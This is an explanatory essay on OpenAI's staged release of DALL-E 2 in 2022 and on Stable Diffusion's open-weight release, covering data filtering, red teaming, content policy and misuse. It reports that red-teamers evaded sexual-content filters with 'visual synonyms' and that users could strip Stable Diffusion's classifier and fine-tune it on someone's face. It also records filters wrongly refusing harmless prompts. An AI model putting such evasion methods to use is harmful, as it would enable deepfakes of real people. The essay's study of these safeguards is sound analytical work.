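# DALL-E 2's Waitlist and Content Policy as a Release Experiment

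## How OpenAI prepared DALL-E 2 for release, up to April 2022

DALL-E 2 is a text-to-image AI model, which produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. OpenAI, a San Francisco AI company with a billion dollars of backing from Microsoft, unveiled it in April 2022, after outside experts had tested it. OpenAI first gave access to a few hundred chosen people, then to people from a waitlist, and from 28 September to anyone who signed up. In August, while access was still limited, Stability AI published a comparable model, Stable Diffusion, for anyone to download and run.

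Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe how DALL-E 2 works. It relies on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers ("embeddings"), so that a picture and a fitting caption land close together. Given a caption *y*, a component called the prior produces an image embedding *z*, a rough numerical summary of what the picture should contain. A second component, the decoder, then produces the picture *x*:

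P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y)

The equation holds because each picture has exactly one embedding. The decoder is a diffusion model, a network trained to recover clean images from copies with random noise added. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the embedding and the caption. DALL-E 2's decoder makes an image of 64 by 64 pixels, which two more diffusion models enlarge to 1,024 by 1,024.

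The system can also alter existing pictures. When OpenAI's Alex Nichol demonstrated it for the New York Times article *Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command* (2022), he erased the trumpet from a picture of a teddy bear and typed a request for a guitar, which appeared between the bear's arms. This kind of editing is useful to illustrators, and also to anyone who wants to make a deepfake, a realistic synthetic image of a real person in a scene that never happened.

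People were making deepfakes before 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that skilled users had long pasted faces onto bodies in Photoshop, and that AI "nudification" tools had become more common from 2017 onward. But the older methods took time or expertise, or gave results that people could easily recognise as fake. OpenAI's researchers worried that DALL-E 2 removed many of these obstacles. Ramesh and colleagues wrote that its better performance raised the risks above those of GLIDE, the company's previous image model, because images show fewer signs of being synthetic as the technology improves.

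Pamela Mishkin, Lama Ahmad, Miles Brundage and two other OpenAI staff described the dangers at more length in the model's system card, a developer's document on a system's risks, limits and safeguards. In a passage that the AI Incident Database reproduces, they warned of deceptive content and of damage to people's trust in images generally. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), the card also showed the pictures that DALL-E 2 produced for "lawyers" and "flight attendant" as examples of the model's gender and racial bias.

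### Ways of releasing a model

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access that a developer can give to such a model, from fully closed to fully open. Three terms matter most for DALL-E 2.

- **Hosted access** means that people use the model only through the developer's own servers. The developer can filter requests, log them and cut users off, but outside researchers can do little more than type something in and look at what comes out.
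- **Open-weight release** means publishing the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run the model, study it properly and alter it, and can also strip out its safety filters.
- **Staged release** means widening access in steps, with time in between to study use and fix problems.

Before DALL-E 2, OpenAI had tried a staged release that ended in open weights. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but withheld the larger versions for fear that people would use them for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters (weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In the meantime,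 four universities and institutes studied misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text, while OpenAI monitored public forums for people planning to abuse the model. It found some discussion of abuse, which had declined by mid-May, but almost no one acting on it.

This is weaker evidence for staging than it may seem. The lack of observed misuse could mean that the delay worked, or that the danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledged that monitoring public forums would not have caught a government or a careful criminal group. They reported that students had replicated GPT-2 during the delay, and that one group had published its version. They concluded that secrecy is no longer workable once a developer has described a model and released a smaller one, because motivated people can rebuild it. How long staging can delay access to a model therefore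 depends on how far behind other developers are.

With GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, OpenAI kept the weights private and sold API access to vetted developers and companies. It already knew that the model had biases, such as disproportionately linking Muslims with violence. Scholars were therefore probing the model for bias while businesses were building on it. When Vox asked Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team about this in 2021, she acknowledged that it was perhaps something to change for future models.

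OpenAI also had one precedent for images. For *GLIDE* (2021), its researchers prepared a small model of 300 million parameters for public release. To make it safer, they removed every training picture they could find with people in it, along with some violent images and hate symbols. This made the model poor at faking pictures of people but also much less useful, and the researchers found that it still kept, and perhaps amplified, biases in its data.

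OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in stages through hosted access, keeping the weights on its own servers throughout. It expanded the number of users over time, whereas with GPT-2 it had released a larger model at each stage. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) says the preview was meant to help the company learn about the technology's "capabilities and limitations", and Mira Murati, the company's head of research, told The New York Times, "This is not a product." *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), a critique of how OpenAI moderated the system, likewise describes the phase before the public beta as "more like a research experiment".

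The release was an experiment only in the loose sense that OpenAI let some people in, watched what they did and adjusted the rules. OpenAI had no comparison group using the same model under different rules, so if users behaved well, it could not tell how much was due to the safeguards and how much to having picked the users by hand.

### Filtering the training data

OpenAI applied some of DALL-E 2's safeguards to its training data. The model learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, and OpenAI removed pictures of graphic violence and sexual content before training. Its engineers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, reasoning that it is much easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget.

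OpenAI first wrote a specification for each category of image it wanted to remove and collected a few hundred positive and negative examples. It used these to train a classifier, a program that sorts images into "remove" and "keep", and then improved it by active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the images that people label next. To reduce false alarms, OpenAI set the classifier to flag nearly every bad image, along with many harmless ones, and had people label what it flagged. To find the bad images the classifier was missing, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different portions of the labelled data, noted which known bad images they tended to miss, and had people label similar images from the unlabelled collection. It then ran the finished classifier over the whole dataset and removed about 5% of the images. Most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content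 policy.

To check that the filtering worked, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic material when asked for it. However, filtering unexpectedly worsened a gender bias. The unfiltered copy drew more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", and the filtered copy drew almost only men.

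OpenAI suspected two reasons why its filters removed a larger share of images of women than of men. The internet may show women in sexualised contexts more often, so that even an accurate filter for sexual content would have this effect, and the classifiers may also have been biased. Because the filters used only the images, OpenAI could measure the effect from the captions. Across the dataset, filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

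OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It illustrates the method with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, the remaining images are one third dogs and two thirds cats. Counting each remaining dog image twice restores the balance.

Real datasets do not come sorted into cats and dogs, so OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the weights. It gave this classifier images drawn equally from the unfiltered and the filtered datasets and had it predict which of the two each image came from. The weight of an image is then

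weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that an image came from the unfiltered set. The probability that it came from the filtered set is then 0.2, and 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images of this kind are four times as common in the original data as in the filtered data, so each one that remains gets a weight of 4. The formula also works for the pets. Dogs make up 1/2 of the original data and 1/3 of the filtered data, which gives them a weight of 1.5. Cats make up 1/2 and 2/3, which gives them a weight of 0.75, so a dog again counts twice as much as a cat.

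The classifier had to be fairly crude for the reweighting to work. A very accurate one would have learned the filter's exact rule and identified only the images the filter had rejected, whereas OpenAI wanted to find the broad kinds of picture that had become too rare. OpenAI therefore used a simple model on top of a small version of CLIP. After reweighting, the changes in frequency for "woman" and "man" shrank to about one percentage point each, and a filtered model that OpenAI trained further with the new weights behaved much more like the unfiltered one.

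Reweighting corrects only the bias that filtering had added. The unfiltered model's preference for male chief executives remained, and OpenAI described biases in the original data as a harder problem that it was still studying. It is also uncertain how well the test results apply to DALL-E 2, because the tests used GLIDE, which generates images from captions without DALL-E 2's intermediate embedding. The two models are close in realism, with human raters in comparisons by Ramesh and colleagues preferring DALL-E 2's images 48.9% of the time, with a margin of error of about three points. On bias, they wrote that more work was needed on how the change of design affects what a model learns.

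OpenAI also removed near-duplicate images, almost a quarter of the dataset, because earlier models had sometimes reproduced pictures that appeared in the data many times. A model trained on the reduced set reproduced none in a test of 50,000 prompts, and human raters slightly preferred its images.

Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. The system card mentions "publicly available sources", but *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* points out that OpenAI has declined to say exactly which. The paper also calls DALL-E "unsafe by design", because comparable collections of internet images are known to contain harmful material. That conclusion goes too far, since it treats the raw collection as the training data, when OpenAI had filtered the images before training. But nobody outside OpenAI could check how much the filters had missed.

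### The red team

Vox reports that in February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to "red team" DALL-E 2, or look for its flaws and possible misuses, before wider release. The company had made preliminary risk assessments for GPT-3 and its programming model Codex, but *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates its regular use of external testers to the DALL-E 2 launch. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the work was mostly manual, with people typing prompts and looking at the results. There was hardly an alternative for a new kind of system, because no established benchmark covered a feature such as inpainting, in which the user erases part of a picture and the model fills the gap.

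Ahmad and colleagues report that testers got past the defences against sexually explicit images by using "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened those defences before launch. A prompt filter, software that refuses requests because of their wording, is bound to have this weakness because it doesn't check the resulting picture. Such filters can also block harmless requests. In the demonstration for The New York Times, DALL-E 2 refused to draw "a pig with the head of a sheep", and OpenAI guessed that the combination of "pig" and "head" had triggered a filter against bullying.

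Stereotypes were harder to repair. WIRED, which spoke to about half of the red team, reported that prompts about a man in prison or an angry man had returned images of men of colour in eight out of eight attempts. Eight images is a small sample, and testers looking for faults will remember striking runs, but a model that drew men of colour half the time would produce eight in a row by chance only once in 256 tries. The testers could not trace the pattern's source because OpenAI did not give them access to the training data. Such access did not become a standard part of red teaming either. The four kinds of access that Ahmad and colleagues compare in their later paper all involve some version of the model or the finished system.

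OpenAI followed only part of the team's advice. Vox reports that one of the main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so. The April preview went to about 400 people, for non-commercial use only. Several members told WIRED that they had also wanted a model that could not generate faces at all. OpenAI had gone further than that with the small GLIDE model, so it knew this was feasible. It chose instead to let DALL-E 2 draw people and to control what users did with the results, which meant relying far more on rules and enforcement.

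Some critics doubted that OpenAI should offer a preview yet. Vox raised this with Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, who co-wrote the system card. Brundage answered that no one had a foolproof solution to bias, that much of the work for now was being open with users about the remaining limits, and that a small group of users would show researchers problems they could not foresee. He called it valuable "to get in contact with reality". Vox objected that many of the problems were already known, and that it did not take 400 users to find that the model draws stereotypes. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, added that the field had no standard measures of bias, which makes it hard to say what a preview would have to show before the next step was safe.

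Brundage's argument is the better one for misuse, which depends a lot on what people think to try, as the visual synonyms had just shown. It is weak for bias, because the red team had found the problem with a handful of prompts and more users would mostly supply more examples.

Brundage also gave Vox a reason unrelated to safety: some OpenAI researchers were keen to release the model because they could see others catching up. The system card acknowledged a related danger, that even a harmless preview might lead others to invest more in the same technology. By the time The New York Times covered DALL-E 2's launch, Boris Dayma, an independent researcher in Houston, had already built and released a simpler model based on OpenAI's paper on an early version of DALL-E.

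## The waitlist and the content policy, April to September 2022

After opening the preview in April, OpenAI widened access to DALL-E 2 three times and changed its rules on faces twice.

| Date (2022) | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Rules on faces |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 400 people, half of them OpenAI staff, for non-commercial use | OpenAI asks users not to share photorealistic faces publicly. The system refuses to depict prominent politicians. |
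| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week from the waitlist | No change |
| 21 June | No change | Users may share realistic faces of invented people. The system rejects uploads of realistic faces and likenesses of any public figure. |
| 20 July | A million people from the waitlist, invited over the following weeks, with paid credits and commercial rights | No change |
| 19 September | No change | Users may upload photos of real people who have consented. Likenesses of public figures stay banned. |
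| 28 September | Anyone who signs up; 1.5 million users now make 2 million images a day | No change |

These dates come from announcements and news reports from the time. The current version of OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) puts the preview, the weekly admissions and the July step a month too early. An archived copy of the post has the right months, so the error appeared later.

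### The first 400 users

Sources differ on how many people the preview started with. OpenAI later counted 200 "artists, researchers, and trusted users", while Vox reported about 400 people. A breakdown in Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* probably explains the gap, because 200 of the 400 were OpenAI employees. Most of the other 200 already had a tie to the company, since 165 were "company friends", including board members, a few Microsoft employees, and friends and family of staff. Ten were creative professionals, which leaves about 25 places for researchers.

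OpenAI said it capped access at 400 people so that there would be few enough images for humans to review them and study possible misuse. The company was also short of computing power. NPR's *Surreal or too real?*, carried by Michigan Public, reported that officials worried too many simultaneous users would overload the servers, and that testers could make only 50 images a day. The waitlist was therefore partly a way to ration computing power, so its slow pace in the spring can't be attributed to caution alone.

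### What the policy banned

The content policy banned any picture that might do harm or was not "G-rated", the American film rating for all ages. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* reproduces the full text as of 20 July, which lists eleven banned categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, public and personal health, and spam. Users also had to disclose that an AI had made their pictures, and could upload only images they had the rights to.

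Some of the categories were very broad. The political one covered politicians, ballot boxes, protests and anything else that people might use to campaign or influence the political process. The health one covered the treatment and diagnosis of disease and any picture of a person with an ailment. Robert Grimm argues in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* that such sweeping bans run against the public interest in a democracy and mainly protected OpenAI's reputation. A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI could not always tell how a picture would be used. A picture of a stuffed ballot box can be satire or fake evidence of fraud, depending on a caption that somebody adds later and OpenAI would not see. With a blanket ban, the company doesn't have to make that judgement, but it also blocks legitimate uses.

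OpenAI seems to have applied the policy less strictly than it was written, which made the text an unreliable guide to what users could do. Joanne Jang, DALL-E's product manager, told NPR with evident approval about surgeons who used the system to show patients what their bodies might look like after an operation. The health rule, read literally, would forbid much of this.

### How OpenAI enforced it

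The controls worked in sequence. According to Kamachee and colleagues, new users had to register with a verified email address and state their intentions. One filter then checked the wording of each prompt, and another checked any picture the user uploaded. If either filter found a likely violation, the system made no image, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* product page. If the request passed, the model might still produce forbidden content poorly, because OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from its training data. Kamachee and colleagues also list a filter that checked finished images for sexual content.

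OpenAI also used automated and human monitoring. The terms of use let it show prompts and uploads to its own reviewers or to outside contractors, for instance when the system had flagged an image as sensitive. Monitoring can detect behavior that a filter on single requests cannot, such as a user rewording a refused request twenty times.

The last step was to suspend or close the account. Grimm got access from the waitlist in late July, and his first prompt produced a warning that further violations might lead to automatic suspension. Other users reported on Reddit that tens of warnings in as many minutes would get an account closed. This was a sensible way to stop people from looking for gaps in the filter, but it also made it risky for outside researchers to study what the filter blocked.

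The waitlist made the threat of a ban stronger. In May, a banned user lost access that very few people had and could not simply sign up again. From 28 September, a banned user could sign up with another email address and phone number, although OpenAI made this less convenient by rejecting virtual numbers.

OpenAI also kept rights over images that had left its servers. Until November it owned every image that users generated and licensed the images back to them, and anyone who broke the rules could lose the right to use theirs. Grimm doubts that this gave OpenAI much control. Purely AI-generated images have no copyright in the United States, so OpenAI could not have sent an ordinary copyright takedown notice. It would have had to find the image and then sue for breach of contract.

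### Harmless prompts that the filters refused

When Marcus, Davis and Aaronson tested DALL-E 2 on deliberately difficult prompts for *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022), the system refused "tug-of-war", apparently because it contains the word "war". Bogdana Rakova, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, asked a friend with access to try a prompt about DALL-E 2's feelings for "environmental degradation". The system refused that too, without giving a reason. Rakova read the policy but could not tell whether the prompt had counted as political, deceptive, or, because of the word "degradation", harassment. Her only recourse was to email a general support address.

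The filter refused Grimm's prompt "The crucified pope, painting by Francis Bacon", which he calls entirely reasonable. It is reasonable as art, but a crucifixion shows violence and suffering, which the policy banned, so the filter may have applied a broad rule correctly. Refusing "tug-of-war" was plainly a mistake. A better filter would fix that mistake, but it wouldn't prevent refusals that result from the policy's breadth.

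The refusal with the most troubling implications, reported in WIRED's *DALL-E 2 Creates Incredible Images—and Biased Ones You Don't See* (2022), was of a prompt about a transgender couple. If a filter blocks prompts because they name a group of people, members of that group become harder to depict. OpenAI had already encountered a similar problem in its training data, where filtering out sexual images had removed images of women more often than images of men.

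It is unclear how the prompt filter worked. Many users assumed that it was a list of forbidden words, which would explain the "tug-of-war" case. Grimm concluded from his experiments in the summer that it was a language model, probably derived from GPT-3. Both could be right, since OpenAI reported in May that it had improved its text filters. The company did not publish how often the filters blocked harmless requests, so outsiders could not weigh those errors against the misuse the filters prevented.

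### What the May figures show

On 18 May, when it began admitting people from the waitlist, OpenAI reported that users had created over 3 million images. Automated checks had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible.

If users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, OpenAI would have flagged fewer than 1,500 (0.05%) and confirmed about 450 at most. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) gives 450 as the actual number, but it applied the rate to every image generated, while OpenAI had measured only the downloaded and shared ones. If users downloaded or shared a tenth of what they made, the figures fall to fewer than 150 flagged and about 45 confirmed. The bans also suggest that 450 is too high, or that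 a few people committed many of the violations, because OpenAI could hardly have banned 450 accounts in six weeks from a preview that began with 400 people.

These low numbers are some evidence that the preview went well, but much weaker evidence that DALL-E 2 was hard to misuse.

The figures count only what the checks caught. We can infer from the 30% that most alarms were false, but not how many violations raised no alarm. If the checks had missed nine violations out of ten, OpenAI would have published the same percentages. The figures also leave out prompts that the filters refused, since those never became images. A reader therefore cannot tell whether users rarely tried to make forbidden pictures or tried often and failed, and the two possibilities have very different implications for a larger release.

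Most importantly, OpenAI had picked the first users by hand, and the behavior of colleagues and their friends is weak evidence of what a million strangers would do.

### New rules on faces in June

In the same May announcement, OpenAI said it had asked users not to share photorealistic faces while it worked on the biases DALL-E 2 had learned from its training data. It believed this had limited potential harm, and planned to keep the practice for the time being.

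Five weeks later, OpenAI dropped its restriction on sharing realistic faces generated by DALL-E 2. In a message to users, reproduced in the thread *New DALL-E content sharing policy* on its community forum, it credited two new safeguards. The system would reject uploads containing realistic faces, and it would reject attempts to depict any public figure, where previously it had blocked only prominent politicians. DALL-E 2 could already generate realistic faces, and Vice reported that testers could now share them. Some coverage wrongly described the change as permission to generate them.

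If the two safeguards stop users from uploading real faces and from generating them by naming celebrities, any realistic face the model produces should belong to no real person. Private individuals would get most of their protection from the upload ban, because a model is unlikely to reproduce their faces from their names. The ban applied even to users' pictures of themselves.

However, both safeguards were aimed at deception, while the reason OpenAI had given in May was bias. Images of people who do not exist can still show stereotypes, and OpenAI announced no remedy for that until July.

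It was also unclear whom the rule on public figures covered. One forum member asked whether it applied to the dead, such as Napoleon or Elvis, and what would happen to the Mona Lisa. The July policy banned images of "public figures (including celebrities)" but did not define the term further. The same member expected the debate not to matter, because competitors with looser rules would soon appear.

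### The July change to images of people

Shortly before OpenAI invited a million people, it introduced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The technique applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". After the change, users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

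The company did not explain how the technique worked, and users found out within days. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes a test by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. Zhang entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says", and DALL-E 2 drew a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A similar prompt for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". Evidently the system was adding words to the end of the prompt, and the model drew them as the sign's text.

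OpenAI then confirmed to New Scientist that it modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender, with weights based on the world's population. For "a CEO", the model might receive a request for a female CEO. The fix left the model itself unchanged, so OpenAI could apply it quickly to every user at once, without retraining. It could help with the stereotyped lawyers and flight attendants in the system card, but not with stereotypes about anything other than race and gender.

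The "12 times" figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting point, the number of users it asked or the prompts they saw. If the figure compares two percentages, at most about 8% of users could have called the images diverse beforehand, because 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%. The result could be a rise from 8% to 96%, or from 1% to 12%. In the second case, most users would still not have called the images diverse.

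Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change a "sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased without addressing the social causes. That is true, but users who ask for pictures of a doctor are still better off getting a wider range of doctors. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute raised a objection that is harder to answer, which was that OpenAI's secrecy left the public unable to judge the model's quality and having to guess how the fix worked. Telling users that their prompts were being edited would not have weakened any safeguard, because the edits were not a filter that people could learn to evade.

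### From 1,000 a week to a million

In *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), published on 20 July, OpenAI promised to invite a million people over the coming weeks. At the May rate of 1,000 invitations a week, this would have taken about 19 years.

OpenAI's timeline shows no step between 1,000 a week and the million, though it may have raised the weekly number first, since it had said in May that it hoped to speed up as it gained confidence. If the limit stayed at 1,000, roughly 9,000 people had come in from the waitlist by 20 July. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) reports that DALL-E had more than a million users by the end of August, or about 165,000 new users a week after 20 July.

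This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a staged release. A group of several thousand users can reveal common problems, but it will probably not include many people determined to cause harm, and it cannot show how a review system copes with a hundred times the traffic. OpenAI could point to the June rules on faces, more accurate filters and the diversity technique, but it did not update the violation figures from May. Jang acknowledged to NPR that there were still "a lot of unknown unknowns". Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, expected that a million new users would eventually produce troubling examples: "People are going to find ways around the rules."

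In July, OpenAI also turned the research preview into a commercial product. Each user got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each credit covered one prompt, which returned four images, so a purchased image cost about three cents. Users could now sell their images, including those made during the preview.

### Real faces and open sign-up in September

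On 19 September, four weeks after the release of Stable Diffusion, OpenAI again allowed users to upload photos of real people. Its email to users, which Gizmodo (2022) obtained, listed the requests behind the change. People missed trying out hairstyles on themselves and editing the backgrounds of family photos. Filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them, and a reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL-E to help patients picture their results. OpenAI wrote, without giving figures, that it had improved its filters for sexual, violent and political content, reduced false alarms, and built new "detection and response techniques" against misuse.

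Users still needed the consent of anyone in a photo they uploaded. The Verge Today called this condition essentially impossible to enforce in advance. An upload filter can recognise a face but cannot determine whether the person consented. The June rule had protected private people by keeping their faces out altogether. Now their protection depended on the uploader's honesty and on other filters to block the worst uses of the picture.

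According to *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, the September revision reworded the rules on disclosing AI's role, deleted the ban on uploading realistic faces, and left the rest of the policy unchanged. The ban on creating images of public figures was therefore still in force when OpenAI removed the waitlist on 28 September. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that day that DALL-E would not render a realistic picture of President Biden. OpenAI relaxed this rule only with later models.

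Creative Bloq (2022) noted that after sign-up opened, some people told OpenAI on social media that the service was unavailable in their country. Users were now making as many images in a day and a half as the preview had produced in its first six weeks, so human reviewers could no longer look at more than a small fraction of them. If the rates from May still held and applied to every image, the automated checks would have flagged up to 1,000 images a day, about 300 of them real violations. A review team could manage that many, but the May rates came from a small group of colleagues, friends and invited guests, and OpenAI published nothing to show that they held for the public.

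On 3 November, OpenAI let outside developers add DALL-E to their own products, with some filters built in (*DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022). By then, more than 3 million people were making over 4 million images a day.

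## Stable Diffusion's open-weight release in August 2022 and the argument over it

While OpenAI was still inviting people from its waitlist, the London start-up Stability AI was preparing a rival model that anyone could download. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, was a former hedge fund manager. Much of the research came from outside the company. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of the software company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion. The non-profit LAION supplied the training images, and Stability AI supplied the computing power.

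### From beta test to public download

Stable Diffusion also began as a staged release. Stability AI first hosted the model itself and admitted testers in waves through the chat platform Discord. By August it had more than 10,000 testers, who were making 1.7 million images a day. At that rate, they made more images in two days than the 3 million DALL-E 2's users had made in the first six weeks of its preview.

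Around 10 August, Stability AI began sharing the weights with researchers who applied for them, just over a thousand according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Within about a week, someone leaked the weights. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August, cites reports that the model appeared on the forum 4chan and that users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. Stability AI officially published the weights on 22 August, 138 days after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2.

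The leak ended the staging only a few days early, because Stability AI had always planned to publish the weights. But it shows why staging is fragile once a developer hands out copies. OpenAI could stop admitting people if something went wrong, whereas any of the thousand researchers with copies of Stability AI's model could make it public. Even on 22 August, downloaders were supposed to register with Hugging Face, the website that hosted the weights, and explain why they wanted them. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew point out in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that this requirement mattered little because leaked copies were already online.

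### Why it ran on a home computer

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* linked to the weights, the code and a model card describing the system's limitations. A week later, the software developer Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, "They released the whole thing." Few people could have built such a model, since Stability AI had trained it on a cluster of 4,000 specialised Nvidia chips. But a great many could run it, because it needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming card had.

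Stable Diffusion needs so little memory because it uses latent diffusion, a method that Esser, Rombach and their colleagues had developed earlier. An ordinary diffusion model removes noise from the pixels of a picture. A latent diffusion model removes noise from a compressed version, and a separate network expands the result into a full picture at the end. Stable Diffusion's pictures are 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values each. The compressed version is a grid of 64 by 64 points, with four values each:

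(512 × 512 × 3) / (64 × 64 × 4) = 786,432 / 16,384 = 48

The model therefore processes 48 times fewer numbers at each step. DALL-E 2's decoder also works on a 64-by-64 grid, but its grid is made of pixels, so its images then need to be enlarged.

People who had the weights could also fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples. Casper and colleagues were especially worried about DreamBooth, a technique that could train Stable Diffusion to depict the face of a classmate or a former partner from only three to five pictures.

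### The safeguards that came with it

Stable Diffusion came with a licence that restricted its use and a classifier that checked its pictures. Still, people often say that it had no safeguards. Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics expert, told KQED in September, for *'The Cat Is Out of the Bag'*, that it had "zero guardrails".

Stable Diffusion's licence, Creative ML OpenRAIL-M, allowed commercial and non-commercial use but made users responsible for acting ethically and legally. Every copy of the model had to include the licence, and any service built on the model had to show it to users. Stability AI could do little to enforce it because it could not see what people did with the model on their own computers. Casper and colleagues also cite research by Peng and colleagues, who found that many datasets released for non-commercial use later reappeared in derivative works under commercial licences.

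The classifier checked each finished picture and blocked sexual content. It was on by default, but Stability AI announced that users could easily adjust it. Users could also remove it. DreamStudio, the company's hosted version of the model, was stricter. According to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022), it restricted prompts for sexual or violent images, much as DALL-E 2 did.

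Farid was therefore wrong about what Stability AI had released, but nearly right about what the release meant for someone determined to misuse the model. The default still mattered for everyone else, because people who installed the software and didn't change the settings kept the classifier.

The models also differed in their training data, though this drew less notice. OpenAI had removed explicit pictures before training. Stability AI's main dataset, LAION-Aesthetics, consisted of internet images that a program had rated as beautiful, a rating that does not measure safety. ActuIA reports that LAION itself could not rule out harmful content in the larger collection. The difference matters because a classifier is separate software that a user can delete, whereas a model trained on few explicit pictures will draw them badly for every user, at least until somebody fine-tunes it.

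| | DALL-E 2, late August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, from 22 August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | People invited from the waitlist | Anyone with a suitable graphics card, or through DreamStudio |
| What was blocked | Sexual, violent and political content, public figures, uploads of realistic faces | At home, sexual images until the user removed the classifier; on DreamStudio, sexual and violent prompts |
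| Who could see misuse | OpenAI's automated checks and reviewers | At home, nobody until the user shared a picture; on DreamStudio, the company |
| Could the developer withdraw access? | Yes, by closing the account | Not from people who had downloaded the weights |

### The case for open release

Mostaque's main argument was that "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" should not control such models, as he told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson in an interview. Olson, whose column the Taipei Times (2022) reprinted, agreed that a few technology companies should not be the only gatekeepers. But she objected that making a product free does not make it democratic, because democracy depends on governance, and almost nobody would oversee Stable Diffusion once it was released.

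Mostaque answered that several thousand developers and supporters had discussed on Discord when it would be safe to release the model. That was wider consultation than companies usually attempt, but the participants were also self-selected, and the women most likely to appear in deepfakes had no particular say. Mostaque's own account of the industry also weakens his argument somewhat. In November he told the financial company Mercury that only "the big tech guys and us" could build this technology, which would mean that just one more company got to decide whether to release it.

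He also thought people deserved to be trusted. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, he criticised the "paternalistic and somewhat condescending attitude" of many AI enthusiasts and said he expected 99% of users to have good intentions. Artists had real reasons to want fewer restrictions. DALL-E 2, for example, refused to generate a painting of a crucified pope in the style of Francis Bacon. But even a small minority can do a lot of harm with a tool this fast. If 1% of users had bad intentions and made as many images as the average user, they would have produced 17,000 images a day at the rate of the August beta test.

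When Olson asked about fakes, Mostaque said that they were coming anyway and that people would learn to assume a picture might be synthetic. Such skepticism could reduce the damage from a forged news photograph, but it would do much less for a victim of deepfake pornography, who can be humiliated even if everybody knows the picture is fake. In the KQED interview, Farid described another harm of general distrust, the "liar's dividend", which lets people dismiss genuine evidence against them because any recording might be fake.

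Defenders of open release also argued that it allowed outsiders to examine the model. Stability AI says in *Stable Safety* that researchers and authorities can "look under the hood" of an open model, and Stability AI (2023) told Congress that developers could freely adapt it. Farid's experience supports this argument, although he was a critic. Google refused him access to its image model, Imagen, even for forensic research, whereas his team had Stable Diffusion running in about an hour. OpenAI's red team could not trace the source of DALL-E 2's stereotypes without access to the training data. Outside scrutiny is a benefit of openness, but it can only improve the next version, because a developer that learns of a flaw in published weights cannot recall the copies.

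### Eshoo's letter and the reply

On 22 September, Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat in Congress, asked the White House to act against what she called an unsafe release. Her letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, went to the national security adviser and the head of the White House science office. She described images of violently beaten Asian women and pornography on 4chan, some of it showing real people. She wanted the government to consider export controls, which restrict sending technology abroad when it has both civilian and dangerous uses, and to tell her what further powers it needed.

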